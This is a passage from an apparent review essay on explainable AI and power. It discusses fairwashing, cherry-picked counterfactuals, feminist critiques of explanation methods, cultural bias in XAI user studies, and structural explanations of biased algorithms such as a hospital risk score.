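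This impressed the managers until they tried to use the scores. One asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. Starting in late 2019, the recruiters spent four months working with the tool's developers on calibration, which meant adjusting the output to make it clearer and more convincing. They wrote a description of each score and chose the groups of high- and low-performing employees that the new report compared candidates with. The report also suggested interview questions about a candidate's weak traits.

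Calibrating strengthened the recruiters' authority in the short run, as managers began to cite the scores when they questioned candidates and decided whom to hire. Mayer and colleagues suspect that it will eventually weaken the recruiters' position, because managers cannot see what the recruiters contribute, but the fieldwork ended too early to tell.

The choice of comparison groups matters more to the critics. By making that choice, the recruiters determined which traits looked weak, but the managers saw a report that seemed to come straight from the machine. The candidates had no say in the choice. One recruiter gave the example of a manager telling a candidate that "AI shows us you score low" on openness to experience and asking for a response.

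Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences to two conditions. Experts whose clients valued their expertise hid the tool, while those whose clients doubted their expertise displayed it. Experts who met the same clients repeatedly improved their explanations, while those who met each client once did not. Three organisations are too few to test this explanation properly, and none had doubtful clients whom experts met only once.

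Differences in power may also explain why the bank's customers got the worst explanations. The supply chain managers and senior managers were colleagues whose dissatisfaction could harm the experts, while a refused borrower had much less influence. The study cannot separate the effect of clients' power from the effect of meeting often.

### Explanations that reduce complaints

Jean-Marie John-Mathews of Université Paris-Saclay, in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, describes an experiment on the "denunciatory power" of explanations. This is their capacity to prompt the people who receive them to object to a bad decision.

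In June 2020, 800 people from a consumer panel imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The details came from a woman in the German credit data whom a model refused but would have accepted if she were a man. Half the participants read a version in which the algorithm used gender, and half read one in which it did not. Within each half, four groups of 100 each received a different treatment: no explanation, a list of the points awarded for each feature, a chart of Shapley values (the scores that SHAP calculates) or a pair of counterfactuals.

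According to the counterfactuals, the bank would have approved a loan of under 12 months, or a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000. They covered only features that an applicant can change, so they did not mention gender. But everyone who read the sexist version had already seen gender listed among the information the algorithm used.

| Explanation | Negative comments: sexist refusal | Negative comments: other refusal | Wish to contest: sexist refusal | Wish to contest: other refusal |
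|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | Not reported | 58% | Not reported |
| List of points | 51% | 35% | 55% | 39% |
| Shapley values | 55% | 44% | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 37% | 20% |

Among people who faced the sexist refusal, counterfactuals cut negative comments by 17 percentage points compared with no explanation (p = 0.016). They also cut the share who wanted to contest the decision by 21 points, though the evidence for this was weaker (reported p = 0.1). People who received counterfactuals criticised the sexist refusal no more often than the other refusal, but those who saw Shapley values rated it as less fair and less trustworthy than the other (3.3 against 3.7 on both measures, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.005).

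John-Mathews's warning about testing explanations on users is based on these results. A company that tested several explanations and wanted fewer complaints would keep the counterfactuals, the only type that significantly reduced any negative reaction. Counterfactuals also had the least denunciatory power, so the company would end up with an explanation that conceals discrimination, even if nobody there intended it to.

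The result is not strong enough to support this argument. With 100 people in each group, the true reduction in negative comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points. The study compared three explanations with no explanation on four measures, and a p-value of 0.016 would not be significant after a standard correction for those twelve tests. Participants also only imagined being refused a loan, and people who really need one may react differently.

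The list of points also has an arithmetic error in the sexist version printed in the paper's appendix. The points for the applicant's details add up to 243, above the 210 needed for approval, but the explanation gives the total as 201 and the applicant is refused the loan. If participants saw this version, some may have been objecting to the arithmetic. The error does not affect the comparison between counterfactuals and no explanation.

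The experiment is evidence that the choice of explanation influences what people accept. It does not show how companies choose explanations, because John-Mathews assumed that they want fewer complaints and did not observe any of them designing an explanation. A company that tested how well customers understood a refusal might choose a different explanation.

### Making a biased model look fair

Some explanations mislead by design. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They asked whether a dishonest company could find a simple set of rules that seemed to explain a biased model but looked much fairer than the model was.

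The researchers trained one model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and another on Florida criminal records to predict who would reoffend. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often two groups received a given prediction. On the census data, the best set of rules agreed with the model for about 91% of people and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the model but the least influential in the rules. On the criminal records, unfairness was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rules, but the rules agreed with the model only about 75% of the time.

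A set of rules can agree with a model in nearly every case and still understate the gap in its approval rates for men and women. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a difference of 0.13. Rules that approved 72 more women and otherwise copied the model would reduce the difference to 0.058 and still agree with the model in 96% of cases. All the disagreements would be about women the model had refused, who would have the most reason to complain.

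Individual complaints were even easier to deflect. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women to whom the census model had given the unfavourable prediction. For each woman, they found a set of rules that gave the same prediction but treated men and women with similar records the same, so a woman who received those rules would have no sign of discrimination to point to.

There was initially some hope of detecting misleading explanations, because they fitted new people slightly less well than the people for whom researchers had built them. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) made detection look harder by showing that misleading rules could also justify later decisions about other people, and that rules built for one model could be used for another.

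Tools such as SHAP are vulnerable too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues with a biased model that appeared unbiased when it detected an auditor's queries. SHAP and LIME, another popular tool, did not reveal the bias. The paper also cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations produced after the decision instead of inspecting the model.

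*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well. The researchers repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and found that AXE, a measure of explanation quality, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated one. This defeats one known attack, though a company could try others.

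All these tricks depend on unfaithful explanations, so a properly enforced requirement of faithfulness would rule them out.

### True explanations chosen to mislead

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show that a true explanation can hide discrimination too. In their fictional example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and truthfully tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. But she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so by his own standard he should have mentioned gender.

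Their definition assumes that the explainer has a criterion for ranking the possible counterfactuals. A counterfactual e for applicant x is cherry-picked if

rankₓ(e) > 1,

meaning that the criterion ranks another one higher. The definition is simple, but an auditor can apply it only by knowing which criterion the explainer really used.

A second example shows how an explainer could exploit this. A bank rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would have approved her if she were a man earning €3,000 more, which changes two features. It would also have approved her if she were a year older, had a permanent job and earned €1,000 more, which changes three. If the bank prefers fewer changes, it should give the first explanation, which mentions gender. But it can look at both explanations and then announce that it prefers the smallest total distance. On one standard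 scale, the distance is 1.044 for the first and 1.025 for the second, so the bank gives the second, which doesn't mention gender. Both criteria are defensible, and the explanation is still faithful and follows the bank's stated rule.

Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor with the explainer's full code could catch this on census data. The simulated explainer avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship, but claimed that its only preference was for fewer changes. None of the first ten cases looked suspicious, but eight of the first 100 revealed this avoidance. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 cases at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time, so a larger audit would help.

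Chance also makes manipulation harder to detect, because many tools that search for counterfactuals make random choices. Hinns and colleagues ran one such tool 100 times with sensitive features allowed and 100 times without them. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, excluding sensitive features produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An auditor therefore cannot safely infer manipulation from slightly worse explanations, or honesty from slightly better ones.

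These results strongly support the second step of the power argument, that the same facts allow more than one explanation. They also expose a risk in European law, since the Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough. A hand-picked counterfactual could be accurate and meet the Court's standard without revealing discrimination.

The evidence on motives is weaker. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists reasons a company might exploit the choice, including avoiding blame and deterring unwanted applicants. However, Hinns and colleagues simulated their dishonest explainer, and an honest one could produce similar results. In John-Mathews's experiment, the counterfactuals omitted gender because applicants cannot change it. That rule is sensible for giving advice, but a bank could also adopt it to hide sexism.

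### Harbour monitoring and the authority to define the problem

People can also disagree about an explanation even when no one is trying to mislead them. *Conceptual Misalignment in XAI*, a preprint based on a harbour-monitoring case, argues that researchers are wrong to treat explanation mainly as a matter of transparency. The parties in this case understood key concepts differently, which the preprint attributes to conflicting assumptions in different fields and competing claims to authority.

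In a hypothetical case, a port's security staff and its traffic controllers both ask why a system flagged a ship as "abnormal". Security staff might take "abnormal" to mean that the ship could be smuggling, and controllers that it could block a channel. More detail about the model would not determine which meaning the system should use. Somebody would have to choose, and that choice would affect which explanations counted as relevant.

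The preprint's alternative, "Domain Authority Negotiation", treats explanation as a contest over whose knowledge counts. Its goal is "epistemic parity", which roughly means equal standing between the parties rather than a transfer of information from one to another. This bears on the third and fourth steps of the power argument because it locates power in the concepts an explanation uses as well as in the choice of facts.

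A single case can illustrate such a conflict but not show how common it is. The groups' use of different concepts is also weak evidence of a struggle for authority. Security staff and controllers do different jobs, and each group might accept an explanation written for the other if someone translated it. To show that authority was at stake, a researcher would need to find that one group's definition prevailed even where the other's worked better, or that a group resisted a translation that threatened only its status.

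### Helping clients or protecting authority

Translation is also the main rival explanation for what happened in the three workplaces, since people who adapt an explanation may only want their clients to understand it. *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026), which draws on a case study of how people communicate diagnoses, observes that decisions pass between parties with unequal knowledge, authority and stakes. It attributes breakdowns to explanations that nobody designed to be passed along in this way. On this view, inequality makes explaining difficult even when the explainer isn't exploiting it.

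The seed sorters fit this reading well. They asked what managers needed, learned to read the images and gave more useful answers. Their authority grew, but that could have been a by-product of being helpful. Mayer and colleagues describe all four practices as attempts to make clients both understand and accept decisions, and in this case the two aims coincided.

The reading fits the bank less well. Consultants who wanted only to help would have had no reason to hide a clear and correct page from the customer, or to invent a change in the currency market. Confusion may explain part of their behaviour, since nobody can translate a reason they do not understand, but it does not explain why they worried about admitting how much they depended on the software.

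To decide between the readings, researchers would need to study situations where helping customers and protecting the explainer require different things. A researcher could give loan consultants reasons that are accurate, easy to understand and clearly produced by software, then compare them with what the customers hear. Consultants who want to help should pass the reasons on, while those protecting their position should still disguise them. The researcher could also guarantee the jobs of some randomly chosen consultants. If those consultants disguised the reasons less, self-protection would be the likely cause of the disguising.

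A similar test would clarify John-Mathews's result. Counterfactuals may have reduced criticism because they gave people something useful to do or because they drew attention away from gender. A new experiment could keep the same advice and add that the bank would have accepted a man with the same details. If criticism stayed near 38%, the advice itself probably placated people. If it rose to around 55%, omitting gender was the more likely cause of the original reduction.

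The most telling evidence about companies would be their own records of testing explanations on customers. The two readings imply different choices when the explanation customers understood best also led to the most complaints, because a company that mainly wanted to help would still have used it.

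## Whose knowledge counts: feminist critique and epistemic injustice

The German loan consultant who blamed the currency market for a refusal did not expect the customer to object, because the customer could not know any better. Anyone who explains a decision makes assumptions about what the other person knows and how credible they are. Feminist philosophers have studied how social position affects these assumptions, and several researchers have applied their work to AI explanations.

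### Wronging someone as a knower

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker popularised the term "epistemic injustice", meaning a wrong done to someone as a knower, in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. She described two kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a hearer to give them less credibility than they deserve. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a Black defendant who is telling the truth. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or make others understand it, because society lacks the concepts. The gap is unjust when people like them have had little part in shaping society's shared concepts. Fricker's example is women who suffered sexual harassment at work before the term existed.

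Testimonial injustice can occur when someone disputes an AI explanation. Suppose a bank's explanation cites a missed payment and the applicant replies that she paid on time. A loan officer who believes the explanation over her because of her accent commits testimonial injustice. An officer who would believe the explanation over anyone is merely overconfident in the software, but the applicant would find it hard to tell the difference.

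*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) shows another way for people to lose credibility. The experiment put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior, to make corporate decisions. In one condition, an AI system reworded the junior member's views and presented them to the group. The seniors discounted these messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. This only resembles testimonial injustice, since the seniors' prejudice was against the AI and the messages were not explanations. But a bank that let a chatbot relay applicants' complaints to its staff might see a similar effect.

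As an example of hermeneutical injustice, suppose five banks use the same faulty credit score and all refuse the same applicant. Each accurately explains that the score was too low. The applicant concludes that five banks independently found the same flaw, when in fact they all relied on the same mistaken score. Computer scientists call this shared reliance "algorithmic monoculture", but most borrowers have never heard the term and have no other name for what happened to them.

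By contrast, the tenant whose landlord keeps ending the lease can describe the situation, but the bank records only the number of moves, not the reasons. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus Jr. uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where powerful people refuse to use concepts that others have already developed.

Dhar and colleagues apply Fricker's ideas to the question of who receives which explanations, in a framework designed to prevent epistemic injustice. Their table of audiences, however, rates decision subjects, such as patients and customers, as low in both technical and domain knowledge. That is fair if the domain is banking or medicine, but it leaves out what decision subjects know about their own circumstances. The tenant, for example, knows more than any banker about why the moves happened.

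### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

In a 1988 essay, the American theorist Donna Haraway attacked the idea that anyone can see everything from nowhere in particular, which she called the "god trick". She argued that all knowledge is situated, meaning it comes from people with particular bodies, histories and interests, who see some things and miss others. She still thought objectivity was possible, and that people become more objective by admitting that they see from a particular position, because others can then hold them to account for their claims.

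The philosopher Sandra Harding developed a related idea, strong objectivity. Scientists usually try to be objective by keeping their values out of their work. Harding thought this too weak, because researchers who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it. She wanted them to examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence, and to begin their questions from the lives of people with less power. If everyone on a bank's data team owns a home, the team may assume that people move because they want to. A researcher who started with tenants would soon learn that some people move because they have to.

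### The values in a feature-importance chart

In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) apply these ideas to tools that score how much each input mattered. They mainly challenge the assumption that some properties are desirable in every explanation. The inventors of SHAP, for example, defended it partly by proving that only one way of dividing credit among the inputs satisfies certain axioms, and they hoped its principles would guide future methods. Hancox-Li and Kumar ask for whom and for what purpose the axioms are desirable. They point out that even game theorists, who first used the axioms, called some of them "mathematically convenient" and "not so innocent".

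One such axiom requires the scores to add up. If f(x) is the model's output for an applicant and f(x′) its output for a reference case, then

f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ,

where φ₁ is the score for the first feature, and so on. This works well if each feature has a separate effect, but in complex models features often interact. Suppose a bank adds 6 points of risk for applicants who both rent and have moved twice in three years, and nothing for those who have only rented or only moved. Compared with a homeowner who has not moved, a tenant with two moves has 6 extra points. SHAP considers both orders in which the features could be added. Whichever comes first contributes nothing and whichever comes second contributes 6, so each gets an average of 3. The tenant sees two equal bars and may infer that having fewer moves would halve the penalty, when it would remove all of it.

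Another choice concerns features that tend to go together. Suppose a different bank adds 6 points for two moves and ignores whether people rent. Half its applicants are tenants, and half of the tenants but only a tenth of the homeowners have moved twice. The average penalty is therefore 1.8 points, and a tenant with two moves is 4.2 points above average. Analysts can divide the 4.2 points in two ways:

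| Version of SHAP | Moves | Renting | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional (ignores the link between renting and moving) | 4.2 | 0 | What did the model use? |
| Observational (includes the link) | 3.6 | 0.6 | What kind of applicant tends to get a high score? |

In a 2020 paper, SHAP's developers recommended the interventional version for most purposes. They tested both versions on a model of loan defaults by checking how far applicants could reduce their risk by changing one feature at a time. Hancox-Li and Kumar object that real applicants can rarely change one feature alone, and that the recommendation favours understanding the model over understanding its effects on people.

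The observational version can also mislead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that explanations can make a model seem to depend on race when it really depends on something correlated with race, such as age. The 0.6 would mislead a tenant who wanted to prove that the bank had used renting against them, while the zero would mislead a campaigner who wanted to know whom the rule affects.

Finding these faults does not require feminism, and Kumar had already published a technical critique of such methods with other computer scientists in 2020. The feminist argument is also about why convenient assumptions became standard and who is harmed by them. Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the adoption of these assumptions partly to the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in 2001 that a variable is important if removing it seriously harms a model's predictions. Other statisticians disagreed at the time,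 but his approach suited a field that valued quick results. Ready-made software then spread the methods to people who did not understand them. In one study that Hancox-Li and Kumar cite, many data scientists trusted SHAP's charts without being able to describe what they showed.

### Is every explanation as good as any other?

If the standards for a good explanation depend on people's social positions, a bank could reply that its letters are good by bankers' standards and that nobody is entitled to say more. Haraway anticipated this reply and rejected relativism as another version of the god trick, because it also claims to view every position equally from nowhere. Harding argued that researchers can call some accounts "less false" than others without claiming to have the final truth.

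The rule about house moves is an example. Suppose the bank's staff believe that frequent movers are unreliable, while tenants say that landlords force many of them out. The tenants' claim suggests recording why people moved, a test the staff had not considered. Imagine that 10% of people who chose to move default on their loans, compared with 4% of those who stayed put and 4% of those whose landlords ended the lease. The bank's belief is then false about the last group, and a banker can check the figures as easily as a tenant can. If 10% of the last group default too, the tenants are wrong about the risk, though they may still think it unfair to penalize them for their landlords' decisions.

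Under strong objectivity, less powerful people therefore get priority in deciding what to investigate, but the results still depend on the evidence. Similarly, people with different purposes can need different true explanations, but the consultant's story about the currency market was a bad explanation for all of them.

Some standpoint theorists, as Hancox-Li and Kumar report, go further and hold that people with the least power have an advantage in giving accurate accounts of the world. This is harder to defend. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived different explanations, and found that both groups showed unwarranted faith, so a lack of expertise did not make people sceptical. A refused borrower may also accept the bank's view entirely.

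Standpoint theorists usually answer that a standpoint is more than a social position, and that people reach one by thinking through their position together. This makes the claim more believable but limits its use here, because people refused loans seldom meet. It is safer to conclude that people affected by a system are likely to know things its designers do not, which is reason enough to ask them. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) takes this approach to AI in health care, starting from the experience of patients whom medical institutions have marginalized.

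### Explanations that let people answer back

Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI*, argue that an explanation should inform people and also foster "response-ability", their capacity to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. "Intersectional" refers to how race, gender, class and other categories combine, so that a poor Black woman may face problems that neither Black men nor white women do. Klumbytė and her co-authors want designers to ask who benefits from an explanation, who can use it and what it leaves unexplained.

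By this standard, the bank's letter about house moves fails if the tenant has no way to reply that the landlord was responsible, no matter how coherent the tenant's understanding of the rule is.

Klumbytė and colleagues are also suspicious of explanations that appeal only to reason, because people in power have historically dismissed women, racialised people and others as less rational. They call for experiments with other forms. *Disclosure and Dissolution* (Matthews, 2026) describes an artwork that gives an idea of what these might look like. In Dee Matthews's *Climate Chaos Cruise*, a calculated inequality score determines whether participants board a ship as passengers or have to work as crew. Such forms can supplement reasons but are a poor replacement for them. The artwork could convey what it is like to live under a score, but it would not help someone contest one, because a person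 who disputes a decision needs to know what it was based on.

The proposal is a sketch in a short workshop paper, which leaves open whether response-ability can be turned into a general method. The paper favors working case by case over designing for scale, and it asks whether commercial systems could ever adopt this approach. *Careful Explanations*, by State and Fahimi, is a similarly brief work in progress that also mostly offers questions. It recommends "studying up", or investigating those who hold power instead of those subject to it.

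*Talking Back* (2025) describes a more technical form of answering back, in which users could edit a system's rules and explanations and add their own explanations for the system to learn from. This would suit a doctor who wants to correct a diagnostic tool. But a bank is unlikely to let applicants edit its lending rules, so they would need another way to reach the people who can change them.

Even a formal right to reply may help less than it seems to. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, interviewed people seeking land and housing near Chennai in India and affordable housing around Boston, along with officials and the lawyers, case managers and charity workers who help applicants. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, but governments are developing them for similar services. Clear explanations were necessary but not enough.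 Harvard CRCS's summary of the study, *Contestability on the Margins*, lists fear of contesting a decision among the barriers. People managed to challenge decisions largely because someone helped them throughout the process.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) similarly found that decision subjects wanted help making sense of decisions and contesting them, and wanted the right people to take responsibility.

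Critics often suggest that marginalised people contest decisions less than others do. Karusala and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with this, in which vulnerable people faced AI decisions on matters such as loans. Belief in the AI's authority and feelings of indebtedness were more prominent among them than scepticism or a sense of injustice. These studies show what holds people back, but measuring any gap would require comparing how often richer and poorer people challenge the same kind of decision.

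### Whose reasons models match

Developers sometimes check a model's explanations against reasons that people give. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) examines whether the result depends on which people are chosen. The researchers recruited 744 people, divided equally into six groups by ethnicity (Black, Latino or white) and age (under 36 or over 37). Participants judged whether sentences were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and marked the words that supported their answers. The researchers then compared these words with those that two explanation methods identified as important to 16 language models. To make the comparison fair, they used only the 522 items on which all six groups gave the same answer.

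The models' explanations generally matched older and white participants best. On the sentiment tasks, they matched older people better than younger people of the same ethnicity, except on film reviews, where they matched young white participants better than older white participants. There were no large differences between groups on the common-sense questions. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their explanations did not match the groups any more equally.

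The differences were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between models' and people's words averaged 0.29 with one method, and the average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The models were also much smaller and older than today's leading systems, and worked differently.

A poor match is not necessarily a fault in an explanation, either. The study measured plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the film about Iran shows that training a model to give human-sounding reasons can hide its prejudices. The finding matters most to developers who treat one set of human reasons as the correct answer. If most of their annotators are older and white, a model will score higher when its explanations match the reasons older white people would give.

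MIT News' *In bias we trust?* reported in 2022 that explanation methods meant to help people decide whether to trust a prediction can be less accurate for disadvantaged subgroups, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites similar disparities by race and gender. Equal accuracy would not be enough, because people might still differ in how well they can use an explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses "epistemic fairness" to mean that all groups are equally able to understand explanations and act on them, and notes that no existing metric measures it.

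### Who takes part in user studies

Most user tests of AI explanations have taken place in a few rich countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. In 193 of them (94%), they found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect the results. Ninety-nine studies did not report where participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81%) had only Western participants and nine had only non-Western ones. Seventy-five of the 107 drew conclusions about people or users in general, and 63 of those had tested only Westerners.

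Reviews of the field repeated the pattern. Of the 34 that Peters and Carman examined, 28 made claims that were not limited to a particular population. One such claim is Tim Miller's statement that people rarely expect to be given the complete cause of an event. Jacovi and colleagues built their account on research that includes this claim. Kopecká (2021) likewise objects that AI researchers treat the principles in Miller's survey as universal. She combines psychological research on culture with critical social theory and intersectional feminism to study how explanations differ between communities and how power works through them.

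Some evidence suggests that culture affects how people explain behaviour. In psychological studies, people in countries such as the United States tended to cite a person's character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited roles, norms or economic circumstances. For example, the first group might attribute a bank robbery to the robber's greed, and the second to his poverty. Yet 89% of the studies in the review tested explanations that cited a model's internal workings, and only seven considered factors such as social rules or context.

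It is still uncertain whether people from different cultures respond differently to AI explanations. Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the 206 studies compared responses to the two kinds of explanation. Some of their examples differ only in wording. For instance, they change "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise" to a statement that the exercise suited most users at that level. An American applicant might also want to know about a bank's policies and the state of the economy. The review shows that researchers have generalised too freely, but not that their conclusions are wrong.

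### Tailoring explanations to groups

If groups do differ, designers could give each group its own kind of explanation. Peters and Carman warn that this could stereotype people, and a hypothetical example shows the risk. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from two countries, and 60% from one and 40% from the other prefer explanations that cite rules and circumstances. Sending everyone the same version would suit half of them. Choosing the version by country would suit 60% and fail the 40% who differ from most of their compatriots. Letting applicants choose could suit nearly everyone.

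Group labels are unreliable too. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded 185 of their 929 participants, mostly because the ethnicity they reported in the survey did not match the one they had given the recruitment company. Many people had identified with more than one group.

General findings about a group can also mislead designers. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of counterfactual explanations, women relied on the AI significantly more often than men, perhaps because they also understood the model better. A designer might have expected the opposite from a 2025 study by Russo and colleagues, which found that women were more anxious about AI than men and had less positive attitudes towards it.

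Language models make it easy to tailor explanations. *PALMs* (2026) gives a language model a person's demographic profile and a preference they have expressed, and has it write a rationale that uses theories of personality, culture and values to explain the preference by the profile. A second model learns from such examples to predict what other people will prefer. The technique is meant to model the preferences of populations, but a bank could use it to guess which reason for a refusal a customer would most readily accept. The customer would then get a letter based on what people like them supposedly believe. Van den Bulck and colleagues' findings suggest that the letter's detail and tone could also depend on the customer's sex or race.

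Tailoring helps when it responds to what a person has asked for or needs, such as another language or a simpler chart. Information about groups is more useful for testing explanations than for tailoring them, because it can show that an explanation works badly for older people or recent immigrants. These groups may not need a separate version. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) raises the possibility that changes made for neglected users will improve explanations for everyone, much as kerb ramps built for wheelchairs also help people with prams.

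## Explaining the social structure as well as the model

A bank can adapt a refusal letter to its reader's language or culture and still write only about the applicant and the model. The tenant whose landlord keeps ending the lease could fully understand how the bank counts house moves without learning why people like them move so often. A socio-structural explanation addresses that question by citing institutions, norms and the distribution of resources.

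### What a social structure is

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political theorist Iris Marion Young defines a social structure as a combination of institutional rules, everyday routines, resources and physical surroundings that people have to take as given when they act. Her definition also includes the wider results of many people's separate actions, even if nobody intended them.

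Her example is Sandy, a single mother who works in a suburban shopping mall and has to move because a developer has bought her building. Flats near her job cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so she can live further out, and finds a small flat 45 minutes from work. Then she learns that the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. Sandy now faces homelessness, although she and everyone she dealt with behaved normally.

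Social structures exist only in what people do, and Young warns against picturing them as objects apart from people. For example, when families leave a city neighbourhood because they think the suburbs are safer, they take resources with them, which helps make their belief true.

### One fact, two questions

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave a simpler example in 1981, which *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) analyses in detail. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her exam paper is the best. Its being original and thoughtful is not enough to explain her grade, because several students could have written such a paper but only one could get an A.

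That answers the question of why Mary got the A and not Bob. It does not answer the question of why only one student got an A, and no fact about any student could. Without the curve, each student could receive any of three grades, so there would be 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible results for the class. The curve allows only

50! / (1! × 24! × 25!) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵

of them, and every one contains exactly one A. Harder work can change who gets it but not how many there are.

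Suppose a lender has money for only 100 loans and 500 people apply. It could truthfully tell each of the 400 people it refuses how much more income would have put them in the top 100. If all 400 earned that extra income and everyone applied again, the lender would still refuse 400 people.

Haslanger's main social example is a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented and educated and have equal power at home. They have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Women in their community earn 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to give up work. Her decision explains why she quit, but other women with different personalities make the same decision because they face the same options. Haslanger argues that an explanation based only on their preferences would make women's economic disadvantage look like a choice to respect and hide the injustice.

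### When the cause lies outside the model

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, apply this idea to machine learning. They argue that some questions about a model's outputs have answers outside the model. They suggest that the outside constraints on its behaviour may matter most in some socially important uses.

They imagine a hiring model that keeps recommending men for senior jobs. A feature attribution shows that one man's ten years of experience added 0.4 to his score and one woman's seven years added 0.2. An audit then finds that the model subtracts 0.1 for each year of a long career break. Forty per cent of the women had taken breaks, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose breaks averaged one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 for women and 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for men. An attribution could show each woman her own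 penalty, but not that women lose ten times as much as men on average, or that this is because women do most of the childcare.

Their main case is one that Kasirzadeh had cited before, a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care and that measured need by predicted costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. They reasoned that an unbiased score should mean the same thing for both groups:

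E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where R is the risk score, Y is the patient's actual health, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. In other words, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average.

The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme that provided extra help. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

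Explaining the bias fully takes three answers, each of which points to a different remedy.

| Question | Answer | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this patient get a low score? | The patient's care had cost little in the past | None for the patient, who can hardly run up bills in order to qualify |
| Why does cheap care lower the score? | The algorithm predicts costs, not illness | Train it to predict illness |
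| Why does a Black patient's care cost less than that of an equally ill White patient? | Black patients have had less access to care | Improve access |

Smart and Kasirzadeh put the difference in the last row at about $1,800 a year. They attribute it to a history of exclusion and underinvestment and argue that nobody can understand the algorithm's behaviour without knowing this.

That is true of only some questions about the algorithm. Obermeyer and his co-authors found the bias by comparing scores with records, and a developer could correct it by changing what the algorithm predicts. Neither step requires a theory of structural racism. But without the third answer, the mismatch between costs and illness would look like a quirk of one dataset. A developer who understood its cause would expect the same fault wherever a system uses past spending to measure what people need.

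Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that structural explanations are not always useful and that many developers lack the training to produce them. Their remedies for the hiring model are modest, and none would change who looks after children. They would limit the weight given to continuous experience, add a feature for varied careers, add training examples of successful executives who had taken breaks, and have a person review candidates whom the model ranked low because of a break.

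### Repairing a system or changing society

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, propose a framework, RR-XAI, for telling when a technical repair is enough. The name refers to recognition and redistribution, the two parts of justice in the work of the American critical theorist Nancy Fraser. Recognition concerns respect for people's identities, and stereotyping denies them that respect. Redistribution concerns who gets money and other material resources.

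The framework combines Fraser's theory with a classification of bias by the mathematician Paola Lopez. *Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) analyses a system that the Austrian employment service designed to predict people's chances of finding work. People with medium chances would get full support. The service expected those with high chances to manage without it, and planned to send those with low chances to outside agencies. Being a woman lowered a person's predicted chances.

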